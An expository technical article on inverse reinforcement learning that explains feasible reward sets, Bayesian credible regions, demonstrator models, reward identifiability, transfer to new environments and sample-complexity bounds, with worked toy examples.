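# Feasible reward sets and Bayesian credible regions from inverse reinforcement learning

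## Rewards, demonstrations and sets of candidate rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent, called the demonstrator, might be a commuter choosing roads, a helicopter pilot or a mouse in a maze. IRL represents the demonstrator's wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave it its first formal treatment.

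Much of the practical interest in inverse reinforcement learning comes from tasks whose reward nobody can write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Google Maps engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. As long as the recommended routes are good, it hardly matters whether the fitted reward is what travellers really care about. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are mainly concerned with learning someone's actual preferences, where the difference is very important.

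Behaviour rarely singles out one reward. A driver who takes the coast road may like the view or dislike the motorway. The evidence therefore often supports a set of candidate rewards. The feasible set contains every reward under which the behaviour makes sense. A credible region contains a chosen share of the learner's posterior probability. Either set is useful mainly if it contains the true reward, which depends heavily on what the learner assumes about how the demonstrator chooses actions given a reward.

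### Decision processes

Nearly all of the theory uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step in a world with some chance in it:

M = (S, A, P, μ₀, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s, and μ₀ is the distribution of the starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Here the reward function R assigns a number R(s,a) to each state and action, and γ is the discount factor. Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state, which matters when a learner reuses a reward in an environment with different transitions.

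A policy π is a rule for acting. It gives a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state, with

Σₐ π(a|s) = 1

The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The agent's total, its return, is

G = R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of the same reward now. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

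V^π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s, π]

The Q-value asks the same about a state and an action together. The agent takes action a once, whatever the policy recommends, and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, which measures how much better or worse action a is than what the policy would do anyway:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

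V∗, Q∗ and A∗ are the value, action-value and advantage functions of an optimal policy. No action is better than an optimal one, so A∗ is never positive, and an action is optimal exactly when its A∗ is zero.

In IRL the learner knows the MDP except for R and has some record of the demonstrator's behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of record. The learner may see the whole policy, which specifies what the demonstrator would do in every state, or, more realistically, only trajectories, which are finite runs of states and actions. In both cases the learner tries to recover R, or at least narrow it down.

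### Why a constant reward explains everything

Suppose the reward is the same number c in every state and for every action. Whatever the agent does, its return is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ)

Every state then has the same value, every action has that same Q-value, and every advantage is zero. Every action is therefore optimal, and so is every policy, including the demonstrator's. This reward is useless as an explanation because it implies that the agent is indifferent between all actions, but no behaviour by an optimal agent can rule it out.

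Amin and Singh point out that watching the agent in further environments does not help, since an indifferent agent may behave in any way in those too. An indifferent agent might also happen to act just like one with real goals, so an algorithm that could always recognise indifference would have to misread some agents that do have goals. Amin and Singh therefore do not require an IRL algorithm to get the constant case right. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, search for rewards by linear programming and note that a solver may return the constant reward simply because of how it breaks ties.

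A constant reward is only the most extreme of the many rewards that make a given policy optimal. Ng and Russell characterised this whole set, then used heuristics to pick the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. This is a reasonable choice by the analyst, but the data do not require it. Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 to report the set itself. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) describes this as the most common framework in the theoretical literature since then.

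### Three demonstrator models

The argument about constant rewards assumed that the demonstrator never errs. Any IRL method needs a demonstrator model, which is a rule like this one that links reward to behaviour, and three are standard.

The oldest model of the demonstrator, which Ng and Russell used, is exact optimality. The demonstrator takes only actions with A∗(s,a) = 0, so an observed action shows that no other action was better, but not how much worse the alternatives were.

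People make mistakes, though, and a single slip is enough to contradict a good many sensible rewards under exact optimality. Boltzmann rationality, which Ramachandran and Amir used in 2007, allows for slips by making choice probabilities proportional to exp(βQ∗):

π(a|s) = exp(βQ∗(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ∗(s,a′))

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows without limit its choices become optimal. The ratio of the probabilities of two actions is the exponential of β times the gap in their Q-values. With two actions and a gap of 1, the demonstrator picks the better action about 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and 95 percent at β = 3.

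The last of the three is maximum causal entropy, due to Brian Ziebart. The demonstrator here is an optimiser, but of something other than plain return. It also collects a bonus for randomising:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ,aₜ) + (1/β) H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero for a certain choice and largest for an even spread. The solution looks like the Boltzmann formula with a "soft" Q-value in place of Q∗:

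Q_soft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) (1/β) log Σₐ′ exp(βQ_soft(s′,a′))

A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but it values each action as if it would act optimally from then on. A maximum-causal-entropy agent accounts for its later randomness, so it favours states that leave it several good options. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with changes. A traveller who tends to miss connections has reason to take the direct train, even though one who never made mistakes would take the faster route.

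In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) say the model's great practical merit is that it gives every possible demonstration some probability, so a human demonstrator's lapses don't break the inference. Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone actually wants to randomise. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the person chooses deterministically but responds to passing influences the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random. The two explanations give identical choice probabilities, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which is correct.

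Both noisy models rule out the constant reward in most cases. If all actions were equally good, a noisy demonstrator would choose them equally often, so one that chooses the same action nine times in ten is evidently not indifferent. However, the learner now treats the frequency of mistakes as evidence about the size of rewards, and this evidence is only as good as the formula linking the two. Kim and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by at most a specified amount (the slack, η), and assume nothing about which mistakes it makes.

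These assumptions are not interchangeable. As Lazzati and colleagues stress, the same policy leads to different rewards under different demonstrator models.

### Feasible sets, credible regions and confidence sets

The feasible set is the set of all reward functions consistent with the demonstrator's exact policy under a given demonstrator model. Statisticians call it the identified set. Its definition uses no sample of demonstrations and no probability distribution over rewards, so no reward in the set counts as more plausible than another.

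A credible region is a Bayesian object. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and updates it on the demonstrations D to get a posterior. A credible region C at level 1−α is any set with

Pr(R ∈ C | D) = 1−α

If α = 0.05, a learner who accepts the prior and the demonstrator model should be 95 percent sure, given the observed data, that the true reward lies in C.

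A confidence set looks similar and means something else. Here the true reward R is fixed, and the demonstrations are what varies. Imagine the same demonstrator producing data set after data set, and a procedure that turns each one into a set C(D). The coverage of the procedure is the share of those sets that contain the true reward, and the procedure yields confidence sets at level 1−α if

Pr_R(R ∈ C(D)) ≥ 1−α for every possible R

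The probability is a property of the procedure, because once the data are in, a particular set either contains the true reward or does not. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the inference from "95 percent of such intervals contain the truth" to "this one does with 95 percent probability" the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy", and suggests that "coverage procedure" would have been a less misleading name for such a procedure.

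An analyst can compute the coverage of a credible region by checking how often it contains the true value. In many textbook problems with plenty of data, the coverage of a 95 percent region is close to 95 percent. In IRL, however, even unlimited data often leave more than one reward possible. Econometricians call this partial identification, and they call the set of remaining possibilities the identified set. Molinari's survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) reports that credible sets can then lie inside the identified set, which makes them too narrow by the standard of coverage. Rewards that the data cannot distinguish still have different prior probabilities, and the region leaves out the least probable ones, which may include the true reward.

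### Too little data, or too little information

A set of candidate rewards can be wide because the learner has seen too few demonstrations. Ten thousand observed choices estimate a choice probability much more precisely than ten do, so the set shrinks as observations accumulate. The set can also be wide because many rewards are compatible with the same behaviour, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not rule these rewards out.

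Amin and Singh divide this lasting ambiguity into two parts. The first exists because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, changes no optimal policy in any environment. For example, state rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same preferences. A convention about scale removes this part. The second exists because one environment tests only some of the agent's preferences, so new environments can reduce it. Amin and Singh show that if the experimenter can choose the transition probabilities freely, a small (logarithmic) number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward as fully as is possible in principle.

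Noisy demonstrations leave their own ambiguities about the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under an entropy-regularised model in a fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in states the demonstrator never visits. Potential shaping adds a bonus that depends on the current state and subtracts the expected bonus of the next state, so the additions cancel over a whole run.

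Skalse and Abate find that, for all three standard models, this ambiguity does no harm as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was learnt. They find no such guarantee for a new environment. Two rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour equally well can lead to quite different behaviour there.

### Two small problems

Two toy cases keep the different sources of width apart.

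The two-state problem has states 1 and 2, and in each the agent can "stay" or "move". Staying always keeps it in the same state, and moving always takes it to the other. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. At each step the agent collects the reward of its current state, r₁ or r₂, regardless of which action it takes. Both rewards lie in [−1, 1], so a candidate reward is a point (r₁, r₂) in a square. The demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. The learner knows this policy completely, so there is no sampling error and any width left in the set comes from ambiguity.

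The two-option problem is the reverse. A demonstrator chooses between options a and b over and over, and no choice affects what comes later. Let θ be the reward of a minus the reward of b. The demonstrator chooses a with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βθ))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two actions whose Q-values differ by θ. Maximum causal entropy gives the same expression because the choices don't affect the future. The learner observes n independent choices, k of them for a, and assumes a value of β. If that value is correct, infinitely many choices would determine θ exactly, so the set has width only because n is finite.

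## The feasible set under each demonstrator model

Ng and Russell's characterisation of the feasible set assumes that the demonstrator is exactly optimal and follows a deterministic policy, and that the reward depends only on the state.

### Exact optimality as a list of inequalities

Suppose the demonstrator always takes action π(s) in state s. This policy is optimal if no one-off departure from it pays. Taking some other action a once, and then going back to the policy, must never give a higher expected return:

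Q^π(s,π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s,a) for every s and a

When the reward depends only on the current state, it is the same on both sides and cancels. The inequality then just compares the expected values of the next states. Those values are linear in the rewards. Write R for the list of state rewards, P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a for the matrix when the agent takes action a everywhere. The values satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives Ng and Russell's condition:

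(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

There is one linear inequality for each state and each action the demonstrator doesn't take there.

In the two-state problem the demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays, with γ = 0.9. The values are

V(2) = r₂/(1 − 0.9) = 10r₂

V(1) = r₁ + 0.9 × 10r₂ = r₁ + 9r₂

Moving from state 1 is at least as good as staying if V(2) ≥ V(1), which simplifies to r₂ ≥ r₁. Staying in state 2 gives the same condition. The feasible set is therefore the half of the square where r₂ ≥ r₁, with the constant rewards along its diagonal edge r₁ = r₂. It contains both (0, 1), which rewards being in state 2, and (−1, 0), which penalizes being in state 1. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) opens with an example of the same ambiguity.

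Any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies the inequalities also satisfies them, as does the sum of any two such rewards. The feasible set is therefore a convex cone, which is unbounded unless the analyst limits the size of rewards, here by restricting them to the square.

### A recipe for every feasible reward

The inequalities test a given reward. There is also a formula that generates all the feasible ones, including those that depend on the action. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting it becomes

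r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − c(s,a)

Here E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state after action a in state s. The penalty c(s,a) is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. V can be any function of the state.

The formula comes from rearranging the definition of the Q-value, which gives r(s,a) = V^π(s) + A^π(s,a) − γE[V^π(s′)]. Under a feasible reward no advantage is positive, and the advantages of the actions a policy takes must average to zero, so each of those is zero. Every other advantage is zero or negative, and c(s,a) is its size. Conversely, for any V and any penalties, the formula gives a reward under which V is the value function of the demonstrator's policy and each untaken action's advantage is minus its penalty. In the two-state problem, V(1) = 9 and V(2) = 10 with penalties of 0.9 give back the reward (0, 1).

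With n states and k actions, a deterministic policy leaves n values and n(k−1) penalties free. That makes nk numbers, as many as the reward function has, so knowing the policy perfectly constrains the reward but does not reduce the number of dimensions in which it can vary. Metelli and colleagues also point out that the feasible set depends on which actions the demonstrator takes, not how often. An optimal demonstrator who picks one action 99 percent of the time in a state and another 1 percent of the time must value them equally.

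### The same set as a cone and as a linear program

Kim and colleagues describe the set through occupancy measures. The occupancy measure d(s,a) of a policy is the share of the agent's discounted time that it spends taking action a in state s. Apart from a constant factor, the policy's expected return is the sum of r(s,a)d(s,a) over all states and actions, written r·d. All the occupancy measures an agent can achieve form a polytope Φ, a solid with flat sides. The demonstrator, at the point d_E, is optimal when no other point scores higher:

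r·(d_E − d) ≥ 0 for every d in Φ

The rewards that satisfy this make up the normal cone of Φ at d_E. If we treat each reward as a vector, these are the vectors in whose direction d_E is the furthest point of Φ. A deterministic policy puts d_E at a corner of Φ, where many different rewards qualify. Fewer qualify when an optimal demonstrator randomises, because d_E then lies on an edge or a face.

An agent that starts in state 1 of the two-state problem can spend any share of discounted time from 0 to 0.9 in state 2, and the demonstrator spends 0.9. The demonstrator does at least as well as a policy with share d₂ if (r₂ − r₁)(0.9 − d₂) ≥ 0. This holds for every policy when r₂ ≥ r₁, the same condition as before.

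The cone condition involves infinitely many points d, but linear-programming duality reduces it to a finite check. A reward is feasible if some function v of the state satisfies

v(s) − γE[v(s′)] ≥ r(s,a) for every s and a

(1−γ) Σₛ μ₀(s)v(s) = r·d_E

The inequalities make v an upper bound on any policy's return, and the equation means the demonstrator attains that bound. The gap in each inequality is again the penalty c(s,a). A standard solver can use these conditions to test whether a reward is feasible, or to find the feasible reward that is largest in some direction. The analyst can also add constraints, for example to allow an imperfect demonstrator some slack. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to one.

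### Optimal everywhere, or only where the demonstrator goes

Ng and Russell's inequalities require the demonstrator to be optimal in every state. The occupancy version only requires the best possible return from the starting state, so the demonstrator's choices in states it never reaches don't matter. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, argue for this weaker requirement when the learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories, because these contain no information about what the demonstrator would do in states it never visits. The feasible set under the weaker requirement contains the set under the stricter one, and the two are equal when the demonstrator visits every state.

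The two sets differ in a version of the two-state problem with rewards for actions. The demonstrator starts in state 2 and stays there. Staying gives a reward of 1 in state 2 and 0.9 in state 1, while moving gives −1 from state 1 and 0 from state 2. In state 2, staying is optimal because it is worth 10 and leaving is worth at most 8.1. In state 1, staying is worth 9 and moving is worth 8. If the demonstrator's policy is to move from state 1, this reward function belongs to the larger set but not to the stricter one.

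The larger set is safer for a learner who wants to keep the true reward. People are often competent on their usual routes and poor elsewhere, so the stricter requirement could exclude their true reward because of a mistake they would make only in states they never reach. The larger set is also enough for imitation. An agent that optimises a reward from this set may act differently in unvisited states, but, as Lazzati and colleagues observe, it never reaches them if it follows the demonstrator's policy.

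The condition must still account for unvisited states, because leaving the usual route may take the agent into one. The demonstrator's actions must remain optimal however the agent would behave there. In the example, the value of state 1 must not be high enough to make leaving state 2 for it worthwhile.

### Noisy demonstrators

Exact optimality leaves the penalties free. Under a noisy model, the frequency of each action fixes them.

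A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator chooses with probability π(a|s) = exp(β(Q_soft(s,a) − V(s))), where V is now the soft value, which includes the bonus for randomising. Taking logarithms and writing Q_soft as r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] gives

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if the observed policy gives every action some probability, then for any function V, exactly one reward has V as its soft value and that policy as its optimum. The whole feasible set therefore consists of one reward for each V. To prove this, they substitute the reward into the equation that defines the soft value. V solves that equation, and it is the only solution because γ is below 1.

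The policy supplies n(k−1) independent numbers and the reward has nk, so n remain free, namely the values V(s). Cao and colleagues describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. If an agent heads for a state, we can infer that it expects some benefit from going there, but not whether the benefit comes at once or much later.

These are linear equations, so an analyst can search the set for a reward with a desired property. For tasks in which the reward may change over time, Shehab and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the feasible reward with the fewest changes.

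Boltzmann rationality leads to a similar formula. The demonstrator's most likely action in a state is the one with the highest Q∗, so comparing any other action with it gives the optimal advantage:

A∗(s,a) = (1/β) log( π(a|s) / maxₐ′ π(a′|s) )

Since r(s,a) = A∗(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], the feasible set is

r(s,a) = (1/β) log( π(a|s) / maxₐ′ π(a′|s) ) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Here V is the ordinary optimal value and is again free. This set is parallel to the maximum-causal-entropy set and has the same number of dimensions, but the two usually don't overlap. For the same V, a state in which the demonstrator spreads its choices widely gets a lower reward under maximum causal entropy, because part of the state's value in that model comes from the freedom to randomise. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, define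 the feasible sets for all three demonstrator models and note that all three are unbounded.

The demonstrator of the two-state problem never errs, and no finite reward explains that under a noisy model with finite β, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Suppose instead that it takes its preferred action 90 percent of the time in each state, and that β = 2. Both actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so only the values of their destinations matter, and these differ by r₂ − r₁. Hence

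log(0.9/0.1) = βγ(r₂ − r₁)

r₂ − r₁ = 2.197/1.8 ≈ 1.22

The feasible set shrinks from half the square to the line segment between (−1, 0.22) and (−0.22, 1). The two noisy models happen to give the same set here because the most likely action has the same probability in both states. The position of the line depends on β. At β = 4, the same behaviour would imply a difference of 0.61 instead of 1.22, and the two lines would not intersect.

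### Which differences between rewards matter

A large feasible set can still leave little doubt about what the demonstrator prefers. Skalse and Abate classify differences between rewards according to how they affect the ranking of policies by expected return.

For a reward that may depend on the next state, potential shaping with a function Φ of the state, the potential, gives

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

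Over a whole run, the additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't influence that term, so the ranking stays the same. The free function V in both noisy formulas has the same effect, since replacing V by V − Φ shapes the reward with potential Φ.

Redistribution over next states changes the reward for each outcome of an action without changing the action's expected reward. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for reaching either state has the same expectation as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. Redistribution can also change the reward for impossible transitions by any amount.

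Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same way exactly when some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. They also prove that Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy behaviour each determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Under either model, all rewards in the feasible set therefore rank all policies the same way.

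Optimal behaviour reveals much less about the reward. If an agent with three options always takes the first, we know that the first is best, but not whether the agent prefers the second or the third. The same is true in larger problems, because the penalties in the explicit formula are free. Skalse and Abate show that, unless there is only one state and two actions, some rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

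Even the full set of optimal policies can be identified with certainty only if the demonstrator takes every optimal action with nonzero probability. A demonstrator who always breaks a tie in favor of the same action behaves the same as one who strictly prefers that action. The feasible set must include the rewards that fit either case, which is why it contains the constant reward.

### A distance between rewards

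Measuring how far apart two rewards are requires some care. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way in ordinary Euclidean distance and changes no preference. A tiny reward and its negative are very close together and have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate therefore use a family of distances called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". Their standard version has three steps:

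1. Remove from each reward whatever shaping and redistribution could have added, by projecting it onto the dimensions they don't affect.
2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance between two rewards ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. Regret is the return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. As a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, the worst-case regret is at least one constant times the distance and at most another constant times it.

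In the two-state problem, every reward with r₂ > r₁ ranks policies by how much discounted time they spend in state 2. These rewards fill half the square, but they are all at distance 0 from one another. The constant rewards on the edge become zero in the first step, so they are at distance 1/2 from the rest. The width of this feasible set is therefore almost entirely harmless as long as the agent stays in the same environment.

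In general, the sets for the two noisy models have diameter 0 under this distance. The set for an optimal demonstrator can have a positive diameter. Skalse and Abate don't compute that diameter, but they expect it to be quite large in most cases.

### Using the reward somewhere else

A learner often uses the reward to predict or plan behaviour under new conditions. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when economic policy changes, so a model that only fits past behaviour will mispredict. The STARC distance depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so rewards at distance 0 in the old environment may not be close in the new one.

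Skalse and Abate show that if the transition probabilities differ from those the demonstrator faced, even in a single state, the feasible set contains rewards at distance 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in the new environment. The same happens if the discount factor changes, as long as the agent's actions affect which state comes next. Both results hold for all three standard models, for any demonstrator behaviour, and however small the change is.

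Skalse and Abate illustrate changed transitions with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves right, above right or below right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes, and another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so we can't tell them apart from any behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, going right is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

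The change from slippery to dry is large, but after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, a large enough redistribution can dominate the reward. Suppose an action leads to each of two states with probability 0.5, and a redistribution adds 1,000 to the reward for reaching the first and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for reaching the second. These adjustments average to zero. If the probabilities become 0.51 and 0.49, the adjustments average to 20, which may be far larger than the other rewards.

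Changing the discount factor has a similar effect through potential shaping. In Skalse and Abate's example, the agent can reach its destination directly or through a middle state. Potential shaping adds γX to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracts X from the reward for leaving it one step later. These changes cancel under the original discount factor γ, but under a new factor γ′ they add (γ − γ′)X to the detour's return. With γ = 0.9, γ′ = 0.89 and X = 1,000, the detour's return rises by 10.

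Limiting rewards to a range such as [−1, 1] doesn't help if the demonstrator is exactly optimal, because the feasible set is then a cone. Any troublesome reward in it can be scaled down to fit the range, and scaling doesn't affect the STARC distance. A limit does help under a noisy model with a known β. The choice frequencies then fix the scale of the reward, so the limit keeps X bounded.

Restricting what the reward can depend on helps more. Skalse and Abate note that if rewards depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible and their theorem about changed transitions no longer applies. The free function V can still cause problems in a new environment, because V(s) − γE[V(s′)] cancels over a run only if the expectation uses the transitions the agent actually faces. Otherwise, it leaves a remainder that scales with V.

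The learner can use this failure to cancel if it observes the demonstrator in both settings. Cao and colleagues show that a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator's policies under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine a reward on states and actions up to a constant.

Without such extra observations, the learner must choose a policy for the new environment while several rewards remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they make this choice. Some use an arbitrary feasible reward, which often generalises poorly in experiments. Others minimise the greatest possible loss over the set, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. A third group minimises the average loss under some weighting of the rewards.

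The two-state problem avoids all these difficulties because its rewards depend only on the current state. An agent with r₂ > r₁ prefers to spend time in state 2 under any discount factor and transition probabilities. But this restriction is safe only if the true reward satisfies it. If the demonstrator also dislikes the effort of moving, its true reward lies outside the square, and an observer cannot detect this from its behaviour here.

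## Estimating the feasible set from finite data

The feasible set depends on the demonstrator's policy and the transition probabilities, and a learner usually has to estimate both from samples. The plug-in method estimates each transition probability by how often an action led to a given next state, and each action probability by how often the demonstrator chose that action. It then computes the feasible set as if these estimates were exact.

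Metelli and colleagues analyse this method for tasks with H steps, in which transitions and rewards may differ from step to step and every reward lies in [−1, 1]. (From here on, S and A also stand for the numbers of states and actions.) The learner has a generative model, a simulator it can query at any state, action and step for a random next state and the demonstrator's action at the queried state and step. Few real demonstrators would agree to be queried this way, but the assumption makes any remaining difficulty purely statistical.

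### Measuring the error of an estimated set

Take the distance between two rewards to be their largest difference at any state, action and step:

d(r, r̂) = max |r_h(s,a) − r̂_h(s,a)|

The Hausdorff distance extends this to sets. Let F be the true feasible set and F̂ the estimated one. For each reward in F, find the nearest reward in F̂, and note the largest distance this produces. Then do the same from F̂ to F, and keep the larger number:

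Haus(F, F̂) = max{ sup_{r∈F} inf_{r̂∈F̂} d(r, r̂), sup_{r̂∈F̂} inf_{r∈F} d(r, r̂) }

For the intervals [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.3], the two numbers are 0.1 and 0.3, so the distance is the larger, 0.3. The number from F to F̂ is large if the estimate omits feasible rewards, and the number from F̂ to F is large if it includes infeasible ones.

Metelli and colleagues require the estimate to have accuracy ε with failure probability at most δ:

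Pr( Haus(F, F̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1−δ

This also limits errors in behaviour. If two rewards differ by at most ε at every step, any policy's returns under the two differ by at most Hε, so an agent that plans with one reward loses at most 2Hε under the other.

### Why small modelling errors do little damage

The guarantee is achievable because the feasible set changes continuously with the problem. Metelli and colleagues prove that

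Haus(F, F̂) ≤ 2ρ/(1+ρ)

ρ = max over s, a, h of (H−h+1) × ( m_h(s,a) + ‖P_h(·|s,a) − P̂_h(·|s,a)‖₁ )

The last term is the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. m_h(s,a) is 1 if exactly one of the true and estimated policies gives action a positive probability in state s at step h, and 0 otherwise. The factor H−h+1 is the number of steps left, and it gives an error more weight when more reward depends on it.

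The proof uses the explicit form of feasible rewards, which expresses each reward through a value function V and penalties for untaken actions. It keeps V and the penalties but computes the expected value of the next state with the estimated transitions. The resulting reward is feasible for the estimated problem and differs from the original by at most ρ. Its entries may fall outside [−1, 1] by up to ρ, so the proof divides the reward by 1+ρ, which doesn't affect which actions are optimal. Together, the two steps change each entry by at most 2ρ/(1+ρ).

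This bound depends on the policy only through its support, the set of actions the demonstrator ever takes, because how often an optimal demonstrator takes each one doesn't affect the feasible set. One observation of an action is therefore enough. A deterministic demonstrator requires only one query per state and step, or HS queries in total.

The support is harder to learn when the demonstrator chooses randomly, because the learner may miss a rare action. The learner needs about 300 observations of a state to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an action that the demonstrator takes there 1 percent of the time. Missing such an action can cause a large error in the estimated feasible set. Suppose a common and a rare action lead to the same place. The true feasible set requires them to have equal rewards, while the estimated set also allows 1 for the common action and −1 for the rare one. The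 nearest pair of equal rewards is (0, 0), at distance 1. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume a known minimum probability for every action the demonstrator takes, and show that the number of queries needed goes to infinity as this minimum goes to zero.

Overlooking an action the demonstrator takes removes a constraint, so the estimated set still contains every feasible reward, provided the transitions are right and the learner has seen a choice in every state at every step. This guarantee does not hold for the noisy demonstrator models, because any error in a choice frequency shifts their feasible sets.

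### How many samples it takes

Metelli and colleagues' algorithm, US-IRL (for "uniform sampling"), simply samples everything equally often. In the basic version the learner already knows the policy and has only the transitions to estimate. Each round draws one next state for every combination of state, action and step. After n rounds the algorithm computes

C_h(s,a) = 2√2 (H−h+1) √(β(n,δ)/n)

β(n,δ) = log(SAH/δ) + (S−1) log(e(1 + n/(S−1)))

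and it stops when the largest C_h(s,a) is at most ε.

This quantity is an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance. With probability at least 1−δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every estimated next-state distribution and the true one stays below β/n in all rounds. Pinsker's inequality turns this into an absolute error of at most √(2β/n), and the continuity theorem multiplies that by at most 2(H−h+1). Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of samples is at most of order

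(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

If the transitions are the same at every step, the algorithm can pool its samples and H³ becomes H².

The stopping rule needs many samples even for tiny problems. With two states, two actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it stops after about 1.8 million rounds, or 70 million samples. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of samples, while δ matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm.

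Metelli and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can improve much on this in the worst case. Their proof uses two families of hard problems. In the first, one action among many slightly raises the chance of reaching a particular state, and the learner must find out which action it is. This produces the log(1/δ) term. In the second, each action slightly raises the probabilities of half of the possible next states and lowers the rest. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with S, so the number of samples needed to tell them apart grows with S.

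The extra S comes from estimating a whole set of rewards. To plan for one known reward, the learner needs accurate expected values for one value function. The Hausdorff distance covers all feasible rewards and therefore many value functions, so the learner needs an accurate estimate of the entire next-state distribution.

### A restriction that breaks continuity

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state helps when a learner uses the reward in a new environment, but it can make the feasible set much harder to estimate.

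Consider a two-step task from Metelli and colleagues. From the starting state, action a₁ leads to a state called "plus" with probability 0.51 and to "minus" with probability 0.49. Action a₂ leads to each with probability 0.5. The demonstrator chooses a₁. If rewards depend only on the state, this choice is optimal exactly when

r(plus) ≥ r(minus)

Suppose the learner estimates the probability of reaching plus under a₁ as 0.49 instead of 0.51. The action now appears more likely to reach minus, so the condition becomes r(minus) ≥ r(plus). The reward with r(plus) = 1 and r(minus) = −1 is in the true set, but the nearest rewards in the estimated set give 0 to both states, so the Hausdorff distance is at least 1. This bound is the same if the true probability is 0.501 and the estimate is 0.499, or for any smaller error that crosses 0.5.

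If the reward can also depend on the action, the estimated set contains a reward very close to the original one. Under the estimated transitions, a₁ leads to an expected second-step reward of 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, against 0 for a₂. Giving a₁ an immediate bonus of 0.02 makes the demonstrator's choice optimal again. A reward that depends only on the state cannot include this bonus.

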